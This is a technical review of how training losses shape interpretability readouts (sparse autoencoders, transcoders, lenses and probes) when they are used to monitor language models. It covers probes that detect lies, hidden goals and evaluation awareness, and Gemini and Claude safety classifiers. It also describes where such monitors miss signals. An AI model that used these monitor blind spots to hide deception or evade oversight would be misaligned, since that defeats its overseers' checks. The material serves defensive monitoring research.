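SAE errors change a model's output more than random errors of the same size. In GPT-2 Small, replacing a residual-stream activation with its SAE reconstruction produces 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL of moving the activation by the same distance in a random direction. Neither shrinkage nor a few extreme cases explain the difference, since the whole distribution of KL values is higher. The difference also remains when only one token's activation changes. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio is only 0.9 to 1.7.

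A random error in a space of 768 dimensions falls mostly on directions that later layers hardly use, but an SAE's error is whatever its features failed to capture, which may include weaker features that later layers do use. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* also finds that these errors are highly structured, since a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its length. Larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, so a larger dictionary may not help a monitor detect what it misses.

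Lower squared error is good evidence of a better output within one family of SAEs, but weaker evidence between families. Gao and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and found that squared error and output KL followed a clean power law when they held the number of active features fixed and changed only the size of the dictionary. The relationship broke down when they changed the number of active features after training. It also depended on the type of SAE, with TopK SAEs disturbing the output less than other designs at the same squared error.

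Even a very large SAE leaves a sizeable output error. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. With the SAE's reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on a commonly used metric, which compares how much the SAE worsens predictions with how much setting the activation to zero worsens them. Zeroing the activation worsens predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

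### Training on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on an output loss. They inserted the reconstruction into the frozen model and minimized the KL between the original and new outputs, plus the usual sparsity penalty. A second version also matched the activations at every later layer:

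loss = KL + φ‖z‖₁ + [β/(L − l)] · Σ ‖â(k) − a(k)‖²,

where l is the SAE's layer, L is the number of layers, φ sets the sparsity penalty, and a(k) and â(k) are the activations at a later layer k without and with the SAE inserted. This version has no term for the activation at layer l itself. (Their formula lists the distribution with the SAE inserted first, which would be reverse KL if read literally.)

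All three kinds of SAE were trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with about 410 million tokens of web text and an initial dictionary of 46,080 features. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 with similar effects on the model's next-token loss, which was 3.139 without an SAE.

| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in next-token loss | Training time |
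|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| Output KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| Output KL and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

For the same increase in next-token loss, the SAE trained on squared error needed 2.5 times as many active features as the one trained on output KL. With about 40 active features per token, the squared-error SAE raised the loss by 0.228 and the output-KL SAE raised it by 0.099. Giving the squared-error SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data made no noticeable difference, so too little training doesn't seem to explain its extra features. Many of them presumably described parts of the activation that had little effect on the output.

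A readout with fewer active features is easier to inspect, provided that each feature is still understandable. Braun and colleagues had one language model describe a sample of features and another use the descriptions to predict when the features would be active. Among SAEs with similar numbers of active features, those trained on KL and later activations scored about the same as those trained on squared error. Among SAEs with similar next-token losses, those trained on KL and later activations scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10.

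The output-based SAEs also divided concepts less finely. In one group of features, the squared-error SAE had separate features for "led by", "killed by", "posted by" and other phrases, while the SAE trained on KL and later activations had features for "by" or "from" in many contexts. Broad features suit a short account of how the model works, but monitoring might require finer ones if only one of the phrases is a warning sign.

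### Different activations, same output

A language model can produce nearly the same output from many different activations. An SAE trained only on output KL can output any of them, including ones the model would never produce by itself. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, a model with such an SAE inserted reached similar predictions through different intermediate activations. Its activation errors were much larger at every later layer than with an SAE trained on squared error, even though the two SAEs had nearly identical effects on the next-token loss.

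Part of the difference was scale. At layer 6, the output-KL SAE's reconstructions were on average 31 percent as long as the original activations, compared with 92 percent for the squared-error SAE. (These figures exclude the first token of each text, where activations are unusually large.) The model normalizes activations before its layers use them, so changing their length leaves much of the output intact. The sparsity penalty pushes feature strengths down, and output KL does little to counter it. Feature strength in an output-KL SAE is therefore a poor measure of how strong the corresponding signal is in the model, and an alarm threshold based on it would need separate calibration.

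Two SAEs trained on output KL alone with different random seeds also learned quite different features, whereas two squared-error SAEs learned similar ones. Researchers who label a feature "deception" in a KL-trained SAE may therefore not find it again after retraining. Matching later activations made the features stable across seeds and brought the errors at later layers close to those of the squared-error SAE, with only a modest increase in active features.

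Training with either output-based method took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training with squared error, depending on the layer. To save time, Braun and colleagues suggested starting from an SAE already trained on squared error.

### Information that doesn't affect the output yet

Braun and colleagues also found a direction that squared error preserved and an output-based loss mostly discarded. Activations at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small vary most along this direction, with extreme values at the first token of a text and smaller outliers at the markers between documents. To measure how well each SAE preserved the direction, they correlated the activation's component along it before and after reconstruction. For the SAE trained on KL and later-layer activations, the correlation was 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 elsewhere. The squared-error SAE reproduced the direction accurately at all positions.

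To test whether the model needed this information, they replaced the component along this direction with its value from a different text at every position except the first. This changed the output by a KL of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. The output-based SAE had therefore dropped information the model hardly used. Its dictionary was also tidier, with only two features pointing partly away from this direction, compared with a cluster of nearly 600 in the squared-error SAE.

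This result is good for explaining the model's predictions, but it is a reason for caution when using the SAE for monitoring. Suppose a model represents that it is being tested, but that information doesn't affect its behavior anywhere in the training text. Encoding the information wouldn't reduce an output loss, so the SAE may have no feature for it if a later prompt makes the model act on it. An SAE trained with squared error would encode the information if its signal in the activations were large enough, even if it had no effect on the output during training.

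An output loss covers every position in a training passage, so information that only affects a word several sentences later still counts, as long as that word is in the same passage. Training on this loss may discard information that changes no output anywhere in the training text, which could include a response to a trigger that the text doesn't contain.

Matching later activations should give some protection, because the residual stream carries a direction forward even when no layer uses it. It didn't here, possibly because the loss had a low weight. Braun and colleagues set β to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but only 0.05 at layer 10, where they found this example. They write that they didn't iterate much on the design of this loss and suggest that adding squared error at the SAE's own layer might work better.

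### Adding the output loss at the end

Karvonen's method combines the two losses in a short final stage. The SAE trains on squared error for most of its training and then switches to

½(‖h − ĥ‖² + α·KL)

for the last 25 million tokens, typically 0.5 to 10 percent of the total. The factor α is the squared error divided by the KL, recalculated for each batch, so the two terms always have the same size. This removes the need to tune their balance by hand, which can be difficult because the ratio between them varied from 50 to 1,000 across models and layers.

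On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this final training stage closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in next-token loss between the model with the SAE inserted and the original model. With 40 or more active features per token, the resulting SAEs usually matched or beat SAEs trained on both losses from the start, and took about half the time to train. With only 20 active features, they did worse and hadn't finished converging.

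The error that the finish corrects seems simple. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the full improvement. Small extra layers placed after the SAE gave about 60 percent, and combining them with the finish added almost nothing. Perhaps training on squared error produces broadly useful features but leaves a consistent distortion in how they add up, which any of these methods can remove.

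Karvonen also tried finishing training with KL alone. The next-token loss was virtually the same as with both terms, but the squared error was much worse. The combined loss is therefore a better choice for monitoring than output KL alone, because it keeps the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

This training minimizes nearly the same quantity as next-token loss, so a lower next-token loss is weak evidence of better features. Karvonen therefore also used SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. Sparse probing checks whether single features track known concepts. RAVEL checks whether editing features can change one fact about a subject, such as a city's location, without changing related facts, such as the language people speak there. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both remove selected features, the first to eliminate an unwanted association from a classifier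 and the second to disable a classifier for a particular concept.

| SAE and training | Better than with squared error alone | Worse than with squared error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, combined loss at the end | Sparse probing, RAVEL | Spurious correlation removal |
| TopK SAE, combined loss at the end | Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation | RAVEL, unlearning |
| TopK SAE, combined loss throughout | | RAVEL, feature absorption, targeted probe perturbation, spurious correlation removal |

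The changes for TopK SAEs with the short finish were small and inconsistent. The SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout scored notably lower on several tests, although their next-token loss was about the same. The loss itself may not be the cause. Training on an output loss requires whole passages in order, so each batch contains many related activations, while squared-error training can shuffle them. Raising the batch size from 2 passages to 32 made little difference to the short finish, but Karvonen didn't repeat that test for a full training run. SAEBench may also give higher scores to features people find natural, and the model's own features may be messier.

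### Adapting the model to the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted a frozen SAE into a language model and trained only small low-rank updates to the model's attention and MLP weights, minimizing the KL from the original model's output. On Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, 15 million tokens of training closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap in next-token loss caused by inserting the SAE. Reaching a loss of 2.57 on Gemma-2-2B took about 12 hours with this method and 243 hours by training the SAE on output KL. On Llama-3.2-1B, training the SAE on output KL was slower but eventually reached a lower loss.

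The method has a drawback for monitoring because the adapted model differs slightly from the one people use, and its later layers have learned to compensate for whatever the SAE leaves out. If the SAE drops a signal, adaptation can restore the usual output without restoring the signal. Chen and colleagues also found that most of the improvement came on tokens for which the loss with the SAE was already low, so adaptation may help least with unusual text. In Karvonen's comparison, fine-tuning the SAE gave slightly better results than adapting the whole model and left the original model unchanged.

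Adaptation had a much larger effect when several SAEs were inserted at once. Tracing a computation through a model requires readouts at many layers, and their errors accumulate. Llama-3.1-8B had a next-token loss of 3.55 with three SAEs inserted and 7.83 with seven. Adapting the model to all of them together reduced these losses to 2.45 and 2.78.

### Transcoders and the build-up of errors

This problem is worse for transcoders, because they are mainly used to replace every MLP layer at once. Researchers can then follow a computation from feature to feature in the resulting replacement model. But a separately trained transcoder is trained only on inputs from the original model. In the replacement model, its input also contains the errors of all the earlier transcoders, and its output adds new ones.

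A low squared error at each layer doesn't guarantee a faithful replacement model, because small errors can add up quickly across layers. If replacing one layer left the model's top prediction unchanged 98 percent of the time, and the effects of different layers were independent, replacing 32 layers would leave it unchanged only 52 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, since real errors aren't independent and may reinforce or cancel each other.

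Cross-layer transcoders change the design to make the computation easier to trace. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ′ is the sum of contributions from features at every layer up to ℓ′:

ŷ(ℓ′) = Σ_{ℓ≤ℓ′} Σ_j W_j(ℓ→ℓ′) · z_j(ℓ),

where z_j(ℓ) is the strength of feature j at layer ℓ, and W_j(ℓ→ℓ′) is the vector that the feature adds at layer ℓ′. One feature can then stand for a signal that would otherwise need a separate copy in each layer. The target is still each layer's true MLP output, so this remains an activation loss.

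Barez and colleagues report that a replacement model built this way gives the same top prediction as the original on only about 50 percent of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Researchers who study a single prompt therefore usually work with a local replacement model, which copies the original model's attention patterns and normalization factors for that prompt and adds each layer's reconstruction error back in. Its activations therefore match the original's exactly, however good or bad the transcoders are. The error terms contain whatever the transcoders missed, and no feature describes it.

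Agreement can be much higher on narrower tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model matched the top prediction of the original 0.6-billion-parameter model 98.7 percent of the time. The study used small sets of task prompts and tested one position in each prompt, so this figure isn't comparable with the 50 percent on varied text. It also measured KL, but only over the top 100 logits, which leaves out most of the tail.

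*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) follows a common pattern for these readouts. It trains the transcoders to reconstruct internal activations, without using the model's output, and separately measures how replacing MLP layers affects image classification.

### Training transcoders on the output

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) added output matching to transcoder training. It studies what changes inside a language model when it learns to reason at length. Its replacement model combines the reasoning model's attention layers with the base model's MLP layers and adds a transcoder alongside each MLP. The transcoders learn only the difference between the two models' MLP layers, which is a smaller task than reproducing a whole layer.

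The loss has five terms. A sparsity penalty limits the number of active features. Normalized squared error compares the replacement model's activations with the reasoning model's at each layer, and output KL compares their final predictions. The other two terms are bridging losses, which test whether the two models' layers are interchangeable. One takes the replacement model's activation after layer ℓ, runs it through the remaining layers of the reasoning model, and measures the KL from the correct output. The other takes the reasoning model's activation and runs it through the remaining layers of the replacement model.

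The main weakness of training on output KL alone is that a later transcoder can learn to compensate for an earlier one's error, leaving the final output correct. Bridging losses expose the error by separating the two transcoders, so that the error passes uncorrected through the original layers. A 28-layer model has 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible mixtures of original and replacement layers. Bridging losses cover only those with a single switch from one model to the other, and each training step samples one layer for the switch.

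Hu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model derived from it, using 5 million tokens generated by the reasoning model. Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the most probable prediction differs from the reasoning model's. The last column shows how many benchmark answers the researchers cut short because the text became repetitive.

| Model | Top-1 error | Answers cut short |
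|---|---|---|
| Hybrid: reasoning model with the base model's MLP layers | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Transcoders with 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Transcoders with 10 active features per token | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Hybrid with fully fine-tuned MLP layers | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning model itself | 0% | 0.2% |

With 10 active features per token, the transcoders came close to full fine-tuning, which has no sparsity requirement and serves as a practical limit. Some error was probably unavoidable, because the training text came from a different reasoning model. Small differences in next-token accuracy can matter over thousands of tokens, as the last column shows. The transcoders' top-1 error was less than one percentage point higher than that of full fine-tuning, but their answers broke down almost three times as often as the fine-tuned model's.

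Hu and colleagues tested what the bridging losses contributed by training a version without them. Its squared error stayed very low, but the KL rose when they replaced only some of the reasoning model's layers with transcoder layers. The rise was largest when they replaced a run of layers at the end. This is direct evidence that matching activations closely doesn't ensure a transcoder works with the layers around it.

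The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of output KL. Hu and colleagues didn't report a version trained on squared error alone. Modeling only a difference is also much easier than replacing whole MLP layers, and their transcoders used 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical full replacements. Comparing the 9.2 percent error with the 50 percent agreement of cross-layer transcoders therefore doesn't show the effect of the loss alone.

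They checked that their features reflected the reasoning model and not just a workable substitute for it. About 5,600 features, or 2.5 percent of the total, accounted for words that signal hesitation, such as "wait". Removing them from the transcoders more than halved the length of the answers without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, with only a slight loss of accuracy. A readout trained to match outputs would probably fail this second test if it computed the right answer differently from the model.

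The extra losses roughly tripled the compute needed for training, and each set of transcoders for the 7-billion-parameter pair took four and a half days to train on two GPUs. A brief fine-tuning stage at the end of training, like the one used for SAEs, might capture some of the benefit with less compute. Karvonen expects this to make replacement models more faithful, but tested it only on SAEs.

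## Probes and other losses built for one task

A probe predicts one property chosen in advance, such as whether a request is harmful. A monitor raises an alarm when the probe's score passes a threshold. Training minimizes the average loss over all labelled examples, but to keep false alarms rare, the threshold must be higher than the scores of nearly all harmless requests, so it depends on the few that score highest. A probe can therefore have a low average loss and still miss many harmful requests.

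### Logistic loss and its alternatives

A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b from an activation h and converts it into a probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The label y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The usual training loss is logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy:

−y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q).

Because the labels are certain, a probe's cross-entropy loss equals the forward KL. For a label of 1, D(P‖Q) has a single nonzero term, ln(1/q) = −ln q. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is q − y, the same form as the lens gradient q(v) − p(v). Reverse KL doesn't work with such labels because it is infinite whenever the probe gives the wrong answer any probability.

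One alternative is squared error, applied to either the probability or the score s. Another is hinge loss, which for a harmful example is max(0, 1 − s), so it is zero once s reaches 1. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the score of a harmful example.

| Score | Probability | Logistic | Squared error on the probability | Squared error on the score, with a target of 1 | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
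| −7 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 16 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.004 | −4 | 0 |

Squared error on the probability produces almost no gradient for a harmful example that the probe confidently classifies as harmless, much as reverse KL produces little gradient for a missed token. Squared error on the score produces a large gradient for that mistake, but it also pulls down a score of 3, which is already on the correct side of the decision boundary. Hinge loss has neither problem, but its scores aren't probabilities.

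The difference-of-means method needs no optimizer: it subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the result as w. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) points out that this is the classical linear discriminant if both classes spread equally in all directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the method doesn't correct for that.

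In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared logistic and difference-of-means probes for detecting lies by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. On four kinds of lie that differed from the training data, the logistic probe averaged 0.47 and the difference-of-means probe 0.41, both worse than guessing. New logistic probes trained on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question, averaged 0.93 on the other half. Training data therefore seems to have mattered far more than the choice between these two methods.

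The loss may also fail to determine the probe's weights uniquely. In a softmax probe with several classes, adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no probability, so the loss stays the same. *How to Probe* (2025) showed for image models that linear probes with equal cross-entropy can produce visibly different explanations. Using a separate yes-or-no loss for each class removes this ambiguity.

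### What class weighting can and cannot do

Harmful examples are usually scarce, so researchers often multiply their loss by a factor c. If a share π of the cases with a certain activation are harmful, the weighted loss is smallest when

q/(1 − q) = c · π/(1 − π).

Weighting therefore adds ln c to the log-odds of every prediction. For a flexible probe, this shift doesn't change how examples are ranked, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate stays the same. A linear probe's direction may also change slightly, because the weights change how it trades off errors.

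The same shift occurs when a probe is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples but monitors traffic in which one case in 100,000 is harmful. Subtracting ln 99,999, or about 11.5, from the probe's log-odds corrects for this and lowers a predicted probability of 0.99 to about 0.001. The correction assumes that only the frequency of harmful cases has changed, not what they look like.

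Weighting can't supply missing examples. Giving three harmful examples a weight of 1,000 has the same effect as copying each one 1,000 times, so the probe learns nothing about a fourth kind of harm. But extra harmless examples do add information. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples with either equally few negatives or a large set. The table shows the average gain from the larger set for the five best probes. Recall is the share of positives that the probe catches, here with 1 percent false positives.

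| Task | Negatives in the large set | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1,750 | 0.045 | 9.3 |
| Dishonest answers | 340 | 0.055 | 3.4 |

With 50 to 150 positives, the gains in AUROC nearly disappeared. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the larger set reduced recall by 3 to 6 points. Their linear probes used class weights throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what weighting contributes.

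They also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real examples would have. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a monitor checks 10 million cases and 100 of them are harmful, or one in 100,000.

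| | 99% recall, 1% false positives | 80% recall, 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases caught | 99 | 80 |
| False alarms | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.1% | 7.4% |

The second probe misses 19 more harmful cases but gives reviewers about 1,080 alarms to check instead of 100,000. When harms are rare, the false-positive rate largely determines whether reviewers can act on the alarms.

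These rates also depend on whether a case is a single check or a whole task. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) notes that a monitor may check a single task many times. With a 5 percent false-positive rate per check and 10 independent checks, a harmless task has a 40 percent chance of raising an alarm.

Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of harmless data. By Gao's formula, 59 independent harmless cases are enough for 95 percent confidence that a threshold keeps the false positive rate below 5 percent. A limit of 0.01 percent requires about 30,000 cases, with the threshold set at the highest score among them. The guarantee also fails if deployment data differs from the calibration data. In one of Gao's tests on AI agents, thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false positives produced 19 to 20 percent.

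### Why a better average can mean a worse alarm

AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate. False-positive rates below 0.01 percent cover 0.0001 of the horizontal axis, so recall in that range contributes at most 0.0001 to the area.

Suppose probe A scores 80 percent of harmful cases above every harmless one and ranks the rest at random. Probe B scores every harmful case above 98.5 percent of harmless cases but below the other 1.5 percent. Probe B has the higher AUROC, 0.985 versus 0.90. But if at most 1 percent of harmless cases can be flagged, probe A catches 80 percent of harmful cases and probe B catches none.

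Average logistic loss has a similar weakness. If a probe gives one harmless example in 10,000 a 0.99 probability of being harmful, that adds only 0.0005 nats to the average loss on harmless examples. A training set with a few thousand harmless examples probably contains no such case.

Llorente-Saguer measured how far the two can diverge. For each of 12 small language models, the study fitted directions to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. One was the difference of means. The other maximized a smooth version of AUROC, the average over all harmful–harmless pairs of

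σ(w · (x_harmful − x_harmless)),

where x is an activation and σ is the logistic function. The second direction raised average AUROC only from 0.975 to 0.982, but recall at 1 percent false positives rose from 70.6 to 79.7 percent. The two directions were only about 9 degrees apart on average.

An AUC loss rewards correct ranking along the whole ROC curve, while a partial-AUC loss counts only the part below a chosen false-positive rate. Gao tried a partial-AUC loss with a 10 percent limit on a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10 percent threshold rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent, with fewer false positives. With a 5 percent limit, recall dropped from 71.9 to 57.4 percent, possibly because a narrower limit leaves fewer harmless examples to learn from. Gao had already seen the test results when trying these losses, so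 the experiments show that AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions, but not that partial AUC is generally better.

Researchers can also train probes with an ordinary loss and then choose between them using a stricter measure. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) measures the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as the range from 1 to 10 percent.

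### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Every probe used logistic loss with one label per prompt, and the main training set had only 3,175 examples.

For each design, the researchers trained probes from 100 random starting points. They weighted the different kinds of error only after training, when they used validation data to choose the threshold and the best probe. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2.

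The designs differed mainly in pooling, which combines the scores of individual tokens into one score for the prompt. The choice of pooling matters most for very long prompts. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens and the harmful request takes up 100 of them, the request contributes only one part in 9,000 to a simple average. Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights still sum to one, so a very large number of harmless tokens can together outweigh the harmful ones.

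Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more chances to contain a harmless token with a high score. The researchers prefer a design that computes an attention-weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. It builds on a pooling method from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

| Classifier | Long-prompt attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted test error |
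|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum for each attention head | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

All these probes minimized the same logistic loss, and all but one were trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the window design but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

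The weights also had a large effect. An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the window design raised false alarms on 0.2 percent of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.7 percent, but missed 16.7 percent of short attacks instead of 8.6 percent. The weights changed only the choice of threshold and starting point, not the training loss.

If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, even a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent would mean only about 0.13 percent of alarms were correct. A probe like this works better as a first filter than on its own. When the researchers passed the most uncertain 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone.

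### Anthropic's loss for text in progress

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the training loss for their probes, which check each token as Claude writes so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. But the training labels apply to whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same innocent text, logistic loss at every token pushes the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout that text.

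They averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighboring tokens, so that a single spike couldn't trigger an alarm. They then weighted the logistic loss at each position t in proportion to exp(z_t/τ), where z_t is the averaged score and τ was 1. A position with a score of 2 therefore counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can give low scores to the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless conversation, most of the weight falls on the highest-scoring passage, which is most likely to cause a false alarm.

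The comparison used about 7,000 attempts to extract information about weapons of mass destruction, with each probe's threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. The probe trained with plain logistic loss let the most attacks through. Each of the two changes helped on its own, and combining them worked best, with about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeding. The combination also beat a loss based on the highest score so far, which sends its gradient through only one position at a time. This comparison is stronger evidence than one based on AUROC because it varies the loss and measures performance at a realistic threshold. In production, a probe of this kind sent 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05 percent.

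The labels mattered less. Probabilities from a larger classifier and plain yes-or-no labels gave similar results.

### Losses on chosen tokens

A lens can also have a task-specific loss, such as the squared error between its logit difference for two tokens and the model's. A logit difference equals the logarithm of the two tokens' probability ratio. In the soup example, the log-ratio of "poisoned" to "cold" is ln(0.05/0.25) = −1.61 for the model and ln(0.001/0.299) = −5.70 for the lens, so the squared error is 16.7. It would be the same if both tokens were a million times rarer under both the model and the lens. But this loss ignores the pair's total probability, so a lens that gave both tokens a thousandth of the model's probability would have a loss of zero.

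Researchers use logit differences as readouts without any training. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked a model whether an email was spam and compared the highest logit among several spellings of "Yes" with the highest among several spellings of "No". They kept only emails that the model classified correctly. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had answered truthfully. As a baseline for their probes, they used the difference in log-probability between admitting and denying a lie.

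A second option asks only how likely the model is to produce anything on the watch list. If the list's total probability is m under the model and r under the lens, the two-outcome KL is

m ln(m/r) + (1 − m) ln[(1 − m)/(1 − r)].

This loss is the chain-rule term that compares the total probabilities of the head and tail, with the watch list replacing the head. Up to a constant, it also equals logistic loss with m, which comes from the model, as a soft label.

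The main benefit is that a lens with limited capacity no longer has to fit thousands of unrelated tokens. The loss doesn't by itself give rare outputs more weight, since an error on a tiny m still adds very little to it. Like the single bucket for the tail, it depends only on the listed tokens' total probability, so any upward push goes mostly to the listed tokens to which the lens already gives high probability. Comparing each listed token separately, with one extra outcome for everything else, fixes this second problem.

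### Objections to task losses

A task loss trains a probe to detect only what its labels specify. In the experiments by Moustafa and colleagues, the logistic probe had an AUROC of about 0.14 on lies in which a model denied having dangerous knowledge, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than those lies. New probes trained on those lies reached about 0.95, which shows that the activations contained information the original probe, trained on other kinds of lies, had missed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) similarly reports AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets when training and test examples came from the same dataset.

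A probe may also learn something the model doesn't represent or use. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to address this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave each word a random tag and trained a second probe to predict it. Nothing in language explains the random tags, so the second probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. The difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task is the probe's selectivity. Probes with a hidden layer did about as well as linear probes on the real task but much better on the control, so their high accuracy was weaker evidence of what the activations represent.

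*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared trained probes with random directions that had matching statistics, and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. Comparing probes with such rules can reveal shortcuts that control tasks miss. Llorente-Saguer noticed that nearly all the harmful prompts in one dataset ended with a full stop, while most harmless ones didn't, so punctuation alone almost separated them. The study removed the punctuation before fitting any direction. High selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes.

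A monitor can use a warning sign that the model itself never uses, provided the sign stays reliable in deployment. Broader training data can also help a probe detect more than its labels describe. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled for statements that contradicted something earlier in the text. They tested the probes on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, when only one of them had it. It was impossible to tell from the visible text which denial was false, but a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold chosen on the training distribution, it caught 94 percent of the lies with 3 percent false positives. At these rates, if one denial in 100,000 were a lie, only about 0.03 percent of the probe's alarms would be correct.

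## How much a rare output counts in each loss

Probes and watch-list losses give weight to a rare output because someone listed it in advance. Most lens training uses the whole vocabulary without such a list, so the penalty for an error on a rare token depends only on the loss formula.

### The cost of one missed token

Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the lens gives it 0.00000001, while the two agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The table gives the value of each loss for this error and for the opposite one, where the model's probability is 0.00000001 and the lens's is 0.0001. The last two rows apply to this token alone. Researchers use Itakura–Saito loss to score estimates of very small probabilities.

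| Loss | Missed token | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.00082 | 0.0001 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0001 | 0.00082 |
| Squared error | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Itakura–Saito | 9,990 | 8.2 |

The missed token adds about eight times as much to forward KL as to reverse KL, but even the larger amount is tiny compared with a lens's other errors. The GPT-2 lenses that Pettyjohn and colleagues trained with full KL had a KL of 0.043 nats at the final layer and 0.600 on average. Missing the token in every context would add about 2 percent to the final-layer figure and 0.1 percent to the average, about the same as giving a common token a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The lens would have to miss around 50 such rare tokens at once to add 0.04 nats.

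Forward KL also penalizes overestimating a rare token's probability more than underestimating it by the same factor. If the true probability is 0.0001, the loss is 0.00067 nats when the lens's estimate is ten times too high and 0.00014 nats when it is ten times too low. Designers of a monitor who would rather check a false alarm than miss a warning would want the opposite.

### Rounding errors of the same size

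Missing the token also adds about as much to the loss as rounding errors in the model do. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, ran a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same text in several ways. In one comparison, the model processed whole passages at once and then one token at a time. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent, but they round numbers at different points.

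| Number format | Change in procedure | KL between the outputs, in nats | Most likely token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | One token at a time | 0.00000000008 | 0% |
| FP16 | One token at a time | 0.000018 | 0.3% |
| BF16 | One token at a time | 0.0011 | 1.9% |
| BF16 | Different attention code | 0.039 | 8.0% |

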